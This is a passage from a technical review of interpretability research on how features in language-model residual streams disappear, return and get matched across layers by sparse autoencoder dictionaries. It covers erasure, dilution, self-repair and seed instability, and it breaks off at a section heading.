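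The cosine is hard to interpret this way when the stream contains many features. If an addition has a cosine of 0.2 with the stream, 96% of its squared length is perpendicular to it, and much of that could be new. But if the stream is a sum of 50 equally strong, perpendicular features, strengthening just one of them gives a cosine of only 0.14. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that superposition complicates their interpretation and that the measure misses new features when a layer also strengthens or erases old ones.

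The layer-skipping experiments are more informative about what late additions do. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers' computations and almost none on future tokens, but it still affected the current prediction. Late layers might therefore write new information that helps predict the next token, even if later layers hardly build on it.

Cross-layer transcoders can show where the features behind each MLP's output become readable. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with 360 active latents per token that could be divided unevenly among the layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active latents per token, but layer 36 averaged only 0.9. The last MLPs' outputs therefore depend heavily on latents that read the residual stream at earlier layers.

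Late MLPs may still write something new. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer it contributes to, so a latent from layer 16 can write a direction at layer 36 that was never in the stream before. The selection rule also favours early latents, because it ranks each one by its total output across all the layers it can reach, and a latent at layer 36 can reach only one. The reallocation raised reconstruction error in the last nine layers, compared with giving every layer ten latents.

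*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides evidence of distinct computation in late layers. Some transcoder latents closely match single neurons in the model's MLPs. In all but one of the transcoders tested, these latents made up at least 40% of the nodes in the late third of attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence an output. Their share in early layers was at most 33%. The match to neurons makes these latents less likely to be artifacts of the dictionary. However, they may not all be new features, because a neuron can also strengthen an existing direction.

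Later computation probably depends less on what late layers write, but the evidence doesn't show that these layers create few features. The turnover in GPT-2 doesn't show that they create many either, because latents can also go unmatched when features narrow or reconstruction error grows. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so its "later layers" may largely correspond to the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B, where the additions grow again. Applying the encoder decomposition to unmatched latents in both GPT-2 and Gemma would help show how many of them depend on something the block wrote.

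## How features disappear: erasure, dilution and gaps in the dictionary

A latent may have no match in the next layer's dictionary for four main reasons. A block may have erased the feature by writing against its direction. The feature may have been diluted, keeping its length while the rest of the residual stream grew. The model may have moved it to another direction. Or the feature may be unchanged in the stream, but the next dictionary has no latent for it. Matching alone can't distinguish these cases.

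### Heads that clear earlier output

Transformers can erase what they have written. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that an MLP can delete a stored vector of length 1 by reading it and writing its negative. The construction for other vectors is less direct. A similar difficulty arises in trained models because each part of a block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so the amount to subtract is hard to compute.

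Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a trained example in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add a vector to the stream. A model has many more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions, so some components might free up space by clearing what earlier ones wrote. Researchers call this memory management. Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio:

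$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all of $b$ is still there, 0 if none of it is, and negative if $a$ points against $b$.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of one head in layer 0 stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2. Six of layer 2's eight heads wrote against this output and together removed a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes removed more than the first head had written.

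To test whether the six heads were responding to the first one, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the input that determines what the six write, without changing which tokens they attend to. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. This is good causal evidence of erasure, though it comes from a single head in a small model.

The example may be weaker evidence about latents than it seems. On four prompts, Janiak and colleagues estimated the first head's direct effect on the logits by applying the model's output matrix to what the head wrote. The head seemed to favour the right word, such as "bottom" after a phrase about the top of a cupboard. But the estimate hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head writes much the same thing along the directions measured, whatever the text. If most of its output is equally constant, an SAE could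 represent that output with the decoder bias, and no latent would need to vanish when the six heads clear it.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a more selective case in head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

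The head's weights support this account. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.72%, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to that token more strongly than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

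This head acts between layers 10 and 11 in the numbering of Bloom's dictionaries. A layer 10 latent that predicts "love" could therefore weaken by layer 11, but only in texts where the word has already occurred. In other texts, its activations would still agree with its successor's, so copy suppression is more likely to lower the correlation between the two latents than to make the first one disappear.

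Copy suppression also complicates ablation tests. Removing the earlier prediction leaves the head with nothing to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. McDougall and colleagues studied this in a task where GPT-2 small must name the recipient of a gift. After they removed three heads that copy the right name, later heads partly made up for the loss. The head in layer 10 and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of this compensation.

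### Layers that write against the previous layer

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report opposition on a much larger scale in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They computed the cosine between what each layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2, and the opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. If both additions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

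The next layer also opposed the previous one more strongly when Patrawala and colleagues scaled up the previous layer's output. To see which parts the next layer removes, they approximated its response with a matrix and looked at the 50 directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which account for just over 15% of that output's variance. The responses formed two groups, with the next layer removing some directions almost completely and strengthening others by about half.

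Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". Many latents would then last for a single layer, which would fit what Lawson and colleagues saw on single tokens.

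Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a simpler explanation. They ran the next layer's MLP with and without the previous layer's output $v$ in its input. If $c$ is everything the next layer adds and $\hat{v}$ is the unit vector along $v$, then

$$\frac{\hat{v} \cdot c}{\|v\|} = A + C - D$$

Here $A$ is what attention writes along $v$, and $C$ is what the MLP would write along $v$ if $v$ were missing from its input. $D$ is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is present. The next layer opposes the previous one when $D$ is larger than $A + C$.

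In most current models, $D$ comes mainly from how gated MLPs work. Each neuron multiplies what it reads by the value of a gate. With the usual activation functions, a closed gate can have a slightly negative value instead of zero. SiLU, for example, turns an input of −1 into −0.27. A neuron that writes along the direction it reads then subtracts a little of that direction. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed on a typical token, and most neurons in the middle layers wrote at least partly along the direction they read. Together, the neurons made the MLP write against an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size.

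The MLP opposed the previous layer's output slightly more when that output came from a different token, and the two groups of responses appeared in that case as well, so the opposition was not specific to the current token's output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training without the change. The opposition therefore depends on the leaking gates and is only weak evidence that the model rejects particular features.

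Shrinkage could still make some latents disappear. It varies widely between directions, and the MLPs strengthen between a fifth and a third of them, so decoder cosines and activation correlations can change. They would stay the same if every direction shrank by the same percentage. Losses can also compound across layers. Unless later blocks write it again, a feature that loses 15% of its length at each layer has 44% left after five layers, and one that loses 46% has 5% left. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested directions in general, so a layer may still selectively remove a few features.

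Neither study explains the high turnover of latents in GPT-2 small, where Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report that GPT-2's MLPs do counteract the previous layer's output, but that its layers write more along that output than they remove. Their decomposition doesn't cover Gemma 2, the other model that most of the dictionary studies use.

### Dilution

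A feature can also fade without any block writing against it. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model. If a feature's contribution keeps the same length while the stream grows by a fraction $g$ per layer, then after $n$ layers its relative size is

$$\frac{1}{(1+g)^n}$$

of what it was. At 5% growth, this is about 38% after 20 layers. Later blocks read a rescaled stream, so the feature affects them less even though its contribution is still there in full.

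Dilution may partly replace erasure. To erase a feature, a block has to subtract exactly the right amount, which is difficult when it has no access to the stream's true length. Writing larger new vectors makes the old ones matter less and doesn't require such precision.

Dilution is too gradual to explain most disappearances between adjacent layers. In Gemma Scope, the average JumpReLU threshold grows with the residual stream. If both grow by 5% per layer, a feature of constant length that starts at twice its latent's threshold stays above the threshold for 14 layers. At a single transition, only latents less than about 5% above their threshold would stop firing.

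The effect on Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries is less direct. A feature of constant length reduces the squared error by the same amount at every layer and incurs the same L1 penalty, so dilution alone doesn't make the feature less worthwhile to represent. But larger new features reduce the error more, so they may occupy latents that would otherwise have represented smaller ones. The residual stream in GPT-2 small grows at an increasing rate, which should make this competition stronger in the late layers.

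### Moving to another direction

A feature can disappear from one direction because the model has moved it to another. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, the bottom two layers erase the input token from the directions that represent tokens and store it elsewhere. A vector added before the second layer keeps a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, whereas one added in the last third keeps up to eight tenths.

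If one looked only at the original direction, the token's identity would seem to have disappeared. The same process could explain why decoder directions change so sharply between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small.

### Looking for lost features in the reconstruction error

Balcells and colleagues tested whether latents go missing in GPT-2 because the next layer's dictionary has gaps. A feature that is still in the residual stream but that the dictionary does not represent should be part of the reconstruction error $\varepsilon^{l+1}$. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and projected the next layer's error onto the old latent's decoder direction $d_j$. If the error contains the feature, the projection $d_j \cdot \varepsilon^{l+1}$ should rise with the old latent's activation $f_j$.

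They saw no sign of this and conclude that the features probably no longer exist at the next layer, possibly because they split or merged.

Splitting is unlikely to explain the disappearances in this test. Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as having disappeared only if its necessity was below 0.4 for every latent at the next layer. A latent that splits would not qualify, because its necessity is close to 1 for each of its children. Merging is a better explanation, since a month latent that merges into a calendar latent mostly active on other words can easily have a necessity below 0.4. This criterion also selects different latents from those that fail to reach a correlation of 0.95.

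A larger problem is that the error contains only what the whole dictionary fails to reproduce:

$$d_j \cdot \varepsilon^{l+1} = d_j \cdot x^{l+1} - d_j \cdot \hat{x}^{l+1}$$

This is near zero if the feature is gone, because neither the stream nor the reconstruction contains it. But it is also near zero if the feature is fully present and several other latents reconstruct it together. Suppose the old direction is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the stream contains the feature with strength 5, as the vector $(3,\ 4)$. If the next dictionary has latents with directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, they can reconstruct it exactly with activations of 3 and 4. If both latents are also active for many other reasons, the old latent has low necessity for each. The test would then suggest that the feature is gone, although the stream hasn't changed.

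This kind of rebuilding is plausible because training rewards low total error, regardless of how the latents produce it. Bloom's dictionaries explain between 92% and 99% of the variance, so the error can contain few strong, common features. The result is therefore good evidence that the lost features are not in the error, but weak evidence that they have left the residual stream.

A stronger test would be to train a linear probe to predict the old latent's activation from the full stream at the next layer. The table shows the results expected from this probe and from projecting the stream onto the old direction.

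| Explanation | Stream along the old direction | Probe on the full stream | Error along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Near zero | Fails | Near zero |
| Dilution below the latent's threshold | Same length, smaller share | Works | Rises with the old activation |
| Move to another direction | Near zero | Works | Near zero |
| Rebuilding by several latents | Unchanged | Works | Near zero |
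| Feature left in the error | Unchanged | Works | Rises with the old activation |

The error is near zero whether a feature is erased, changes direction or is rebuilt by other latents, but the probe distinguishes erasure from the other two cases. One could then confirm erasure by measuring how much each head and MLP writes against the old direction and repeating the patching test of Janiak and colleagues.

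As in the test for splits, the probe's accuracy must be compared with that of the same probe at the earlier layer. Even a clear failure doesn't prove that the information is gone. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the direction encoding an object's spatial extent from the output of one block. A new linear probe then explained practically none of the variance in spatial extent, compared with 90% before. After the next attention step, a probe could read spatial extent almost as well as without the removal. The stream therefore still held the information needed to compute it, in a form that the linear probe had missed.

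## Re-derivation: features that vanish and are computed again

A feature that has left the residual stream may return because a later block computes it again. To count as re-derivation, the return has to meet three conditions:

1. The feature is present at an early layer.
2. It is absent from the full residual stream at some layer in between, and not just from that layer's dictionary.
3. Its later occurrence doesn't depend on the early one.

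No published study seems to have shown that any feature meets all three.

A feature is absent at a layer if it is no easier to read there than it was before the model first computed it. Some information about it must remain for a later block to compute it again, because a block can only compute a feature from what is in the streams it reads. Suppose a linear probe tells legal text from other text with 70% accuracy at layer 3, where it has to rely on scattered clues, and with 98% accuracy at layer 4. If a probe at layer 7 is back to 70%, the feature is absent there, although the clues remain. A later occurrence can depend on the same clues as the first and still count as re-derivation, as long as it doesn't also depend on the first occurrence.

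### Other ways a latent can return

A feature that seems to vanish and return may have been present throughout, but missed by the dictionaries in between. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports similar gaps along a text. For a typical latent, 5% to 11% of its periods of activity are followed by exactly one inactive token, after which the latent is active again. A barely active latent could drop out in the same way from one layer to the next, where the dictionaries also differ.

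A block may also strengthen a direction that had weakened but was still largely present, raising the latent's activation back above its threshold.

Attention can bring a feature back from another token position. For example, many words in a court report may carry the same legal feature. If it fades from one of them, an attention head in a later layer can copy it from an earlier word where it is still present. In models such as GPT-2, attention reads only from the current and earlier positions, so a feature can't move from one word to a later word and then return.

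Finally, the model may compute a concept a second time while the first result is still in the residual stream. For example, an early block might recognise legal text by its vocabulary and a later block by its sentence structure. The two latents could have the same written explanation but activate on partly different words, in which case they don't represent the same feature.

### Testing a latent found at layers 4 and 9

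Suppose the dictionaries for layers 4 and 9 each have a latent for legal text, and these two latents are active on nearly the same words, but the dictionaries for layers 5 to 8 have no matching latent. Each dictionary takes the residual stream leaving its block as input.

The first test is to train a linear probe on the full residual stream at every layer from 3 to 9. The probe at layer 3 gives the baseline for absence. The test should also include probes on earlier words in the same texts, where the feature may still be present.

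The second test is to remove the layer 4 latent's contribution and see whether the layer 9 latent still activates. The removal has to cover all positions, because otherwise attention could copy the feature from an earlier word and make the later occurrence look independently computed. It also has to remove the whole feature, and the latent may capture only part of it. To check that none of the feature remains, one can train a new probe on the layer 4 stream after the removal and see whether its accuracy falls to the layer 3 baseline.

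The third test locates the block that writes the later occurrence. As with features that seem new, one can split what the layer 9 latent's encoder reads into contributions from the stream entering block 9, the block's attention output and its MLP output. One then subtracts each contribution's average on other text from its average on legal text, because a contribution that is the same on all text carries no information about the feature.

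In the table, "source" means the largest of these differences in the undamaged model.

| Probes at layers 5 to 8 | Layer 9 latent after the removal | Source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Turns off | Stream entering block 9 | Missed detection |
| Work | Turns off | Block 9 | Reinforcement, or a move to a new direction |
| Work | Stays on | Stream entering block 9 | A second computation in blocks 5 to 8, or a backup that starts after the removal |
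| Work | Stays on | Block 9 | Two independent computations with no gap |
| Fail | Turns off | Block 9 | Retrieval from another position, or a form that the linear probes missed |
| Fail | Stays on | Block 9 | Re-derivation |
| Fail | Either | Stream entering block 9 | A faulty probe, since the latent's encoder can read the feature from the same stream |

Even the result that supports re-derivation needs one more check, because block 9 might normally retrieve the feature from an earlier word, and some other component might supply it only after the removal. The check is to confirm that the same heads or neurons write about the same amount of the feature with and without the removal.

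### Latents active at separated layers

A dictionary shared by all layers would make gaps easy to count, because one could list the layers at which a latent is active for each token and look for breaks. Lawson and colleagues expected latents to be active over a continuous range of layers and judged from heatmaps that this was broadly right, but they didn't count the exceptions. The crosscoder measures of Demou and colleagues don't depend on layer order, so a latent with equal decoder norms at layers 1, 2 and 3 scores the same as one with equal norms at layers 1, 5 and 8.

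Sawmya and colleagues saw early-layer latents partially recover in layers near the end of Pythia-12B, which is the closest direct report of features that vanish and return. They suggest that the model temporarily hides directions for individual words and restores them for the final prediction.

Their evidence comes from latent activations and from cosine similarities between layers, so it doesn't show that the features had left the residual stream or that their return was independent. They also used only the last token of each multiple-choice question, so they can't tell whether a feature remained at earlier tokens. And because only one latent could be active at a time, the early ones may have been inactive in the middle layers only because others were stronger there.

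Activity at the end of the model is also hard to interpret, because the dictionaries come from the early layers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* found that a layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small, when applied at layer 10, has 1.38 times the squared error of always guessing the average vector. A shift in the residual stream can also switch latents on. For example, one latent in that dictionary becomes active on nearly every token at layer 10.

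Probes on the full stream avoid this problem. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identify the input token easily in the earliest layers and least well around the middle. Their accuracy partly recovers in later layers, then falls again near the end. The study suggests that the model re-encodes the token, and that the token may still influence the stream even where a linear probe identifies it poorly.

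*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that word identity becomes harder to read in later layers, while grammatical inflection stays easy to read throughout. Probes on the residual stream still identified the word with an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 in the middle layers, so word identity may not disappear when it becomes harder to read.

Token identity is also a poor candidate for re-derivation. It enters the model only through the token's embedding, so any later feature for it must depend on that embedding in some form. A feature for legal text is a better candidate because a later block could compute it again from other words.

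### Self-repair after ablation

When researchers remove part of a model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. This resembles re-derivation, but the researchers caused the loss, so self-repair doesn't show that if the model had run normally, the feature would have vanished or later parts would have computed it again.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the predicted token, excluding its influence on later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20.

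For attention layers in the middle of the model, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. But almost all the compensation for that layer came from MLPs that normally lower the predicted token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Weaker suppression can restore a prediction without any later layer computing the missing feature. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether self-repair also occurs for features, not just for effects on the logits.

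Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head normally adds 0.5 to this logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

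Some of this repair involves no new computation at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream and lowers the factor to $S'$. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as rough because it depends on how they handled extreme values.

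They also found that a few MLP neurons often account for much of the repair. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head's output and do so less when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small come closer to repeating a computation. When the model has to name the recipient of a gift, these heads begin to copy the name if the three main name-copying heads are missing. They also copy it when given the earlier residual stream that the main heads read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that heads in different layers can perform the same task, and that the first to do so may also signal that the task is complete.

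In the undamaged model, most of these backups contribute little to the task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of removing them and scored how well the ranking picked out the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every backup ranks above every other head. The ranking scored 0.60 in the undamaged model, and 0.94 when it was instead based on how much each head's effect grew after the main heads were removed. The backups thus seem to copy the name mainly when the earlier copy is missing, which violates the third condition.

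The trigger may also involve more than the loss of one input. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Selected backup heads contributed more after the full removal, but not when the experiment cut only their direct input from the removed heads. Heads that suppress copied tokens, however, contributed more to the correct answer even when only that direct input was missing.

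Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation reflects a relation already present in the undamaged model. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied just over half of the preference for the right answer. They varied the signal in these neurons by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer was approximately

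$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, the component normally contributes −0.5, and it contributes 1 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, although an ablation would make it look as if the component had started to help.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well, which supports a gradual response over a sudden switch. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads in the name-copying task followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. The share of negative slopes may not apply more widely, because the main experiments cover only one task and one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose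 the components for their links to words about truth or falsity.

Their approach could improve the test of the layer 9 latent. One could halve and double the early occurrence as well as remove it. A re-derived feature should keep about the same strength each time, whereas a backup should weaken as the early occurrence grows stronger.

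## How much of the pattern is dictionary training noise

It is tempting to read the share of unmatched latents as a measure of how much a block computes. This reading depends on an argument in three steps:

1. Each dictionary recovers the features that the model represents at its layer.
2. A latent with no match in the next dictionary therefore marks a feature that the model has changed.
3. The share of latents with no match therefore measures how much the block has computed.

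The conclusion would not strictly follow even if the dictionaries were perfect. A match can break because the basis drifts, even when the model still represents the same thing, and matching can miss a real change, such as a block doubling a feature's strength. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that dictionaries recover the model's features, which can be tested without comparing layers. If the claim is true, two dictionaries trained on the same layer from different seeds should contain the same latents in a different order.

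### Two seeds at the same layer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two dictionaries on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

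*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 96 TopK dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2. Suvorikova and colleagues used five seeds per setting with identical training data and scored the same dictionaries by both direction and activation.

| Study | Model and location | Latents | Criterion | Shared between seeds |
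|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one MLP | 131K | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Suvorikova and colleagues | TinyStories-1M, block 3 output | 64 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 1% |
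| Suvorikova and colleagues | TinyStories-1M, block 3 output | 64 | Activation similarity of at least 0.7 | 29% to 31% |

The last two rows describe the same five dictionaries, which are an extreme case because they have only as many latents as the vector has dimensions. But all five leave 14.3% to 14.7% of the variance unexplained, so training found quite different dictionaries that reconstruct the vectors almost equally well.

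Agreement between seeds also depends on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionary gets wider or as more latents are active at a time, and rises with longer training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion training tokens, the share of latents that were stable across seeds was about 64% with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and close to zero with 256. At that last setting, almost every latent would seem to change between layers regardless of what the model did.

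The type of dictionary matters too. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs at three layers were robust to the seed, which changed the sampled text as well as the initial weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier work on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds, using smaller ReLU dictionaries than theirs. In their own GPT-2 tests, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK dictionaries did. Balcells and colleagues used Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, which are of the more reproducible L1 type.

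Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to compare dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
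|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference. These figures compare a short run with a long one, so they don't measure how closely two finished runs agree.

Song and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs and report it with a standard score. Their score pairs the latents of two equally wide dictionaries one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs. A score near 1 means the runs have converged. Lower scores are ambiguous, since an average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or that half the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, all the latents match in the first case and half in the second. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*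 (2026) avoids this problem by reporting an average, the share above 0.7 and the strict share.

### Which latents fail to reappear

For each latent in one dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 training runs produced a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

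Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They tended to respond to spelling or formatting. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic explanations and in 11.3% of those for stable latents. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

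This matters for turnover rates that count every latent once, because they weight a rare latent for a word fragment as heavily as a common one for a grammatical role. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar imbalance in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. The weakest latents carried about 10% of the activation energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the measured difference between seeds.

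Unstable latents are not simply random, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their directions occupy much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run, although the individual directions differ. For example, suppose one dictionary has four perpendicular directions, and another has

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

in terms of those four. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent matches at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span exactly the same space.

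Every latent in a group could likewise lose its match between layers while the model's subspace stays the same. The subspace comparison by Cho and colleagues is consistent with this, since the main directions of GPT-2's dictionaries stay closely aligned after layer 1. But the comparison covers only 50 directions per dictionary, so it may be weak evidence about rare latents.

A latent with a clear meaning may not reappear in another dictionary. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, but its counterpart in the other dictionary was unrelated, with an alignment of 0.10. If the two dictionaries had come from adjacent layers, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had dropped the feature.

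Statistics from a single dictionary can partly predict which latents are stable, which is useful for public suites with only one seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combined six statistics from one run into a score that ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. A predictor fitted to one seed worked almost as well on another.

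### What dictionaries do recover

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a reason to keep a weaker version of the claim, in which a dictionary recovers the most common features of its training data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that the model builds its vectors from a fixed set of features, with only a few present at a time. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature. Under further conditions on the data and the training, they prove that a sufficiently good dictionary with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

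$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. A feature is therefore safe if it is common enough compared with all the features that don't fit into the dictionary.

To test whether dictionaries agree only because their training texts are similar, one study trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched at a cosine similarity of 0.7. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%. The agreement between dictionaries is therefore hard to explain by similarity between the texts alone. The experiments used embedding models, so the figures may not carry over to residual streams.

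Even if they do, an unmatched latent would not always mean that a feature has changed. If a block adds many new features, the sum on the right grows, and a rare old feature may no longer meet the condition. The next dictionary could then have no latent for that feature, even though the model still represents it exactly as before.

### Unequal sparsity

Dictionaries for adjacent layers also differ in ways that dictionaries trained with different seeds at one layer don't. Balagansky and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, matched latents explain more of the variance in the next layer when the dictionaries have similar L0. In their standard set, L0 is uneven across the early layers and rises from 73 at layer 24 to 116 at layer 25, at the end of the model.

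*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests how a difference in L0 could spoil matches. It argues that a wrong L0 leads to wrong features and shows the error in toy models with known features. If feature 0 tends to occur together with feature 1, the latent for feature 1 picks up some of feature 0's direction. It picks up a negative amount of that direction if the two tend to exclude each other, and none if they are uncorrelated.

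Suppose the two features have perpendicular unit directions $g_0$ and $g_1$. One dictionary represents feature 1 as $g_1$, and a second represents it as $g_1 + a g_0$. The cosine between these two directions is $1/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, which is 0.89 when $a = 0.5$ and 0.71 when $a = 1$. A difference in sparsity between the dictionaries could therefore prevent a match even if the model is unchanged.

The evidence from Gemma is indirect because explained variance depends on how well the dictionaries reconstruct the stream as well as on the matches. The improvement therefore doesn't show how many more latents were matched to the right counterpart. If the model represents more features at the later layer, giving both layers the same L0 will be wrong for at least one of them. It would be safer to train dictionaries at several sparsity levels for both layers and check whether the match rate depends on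 the levels chosen.

### The match rate when nothing changes

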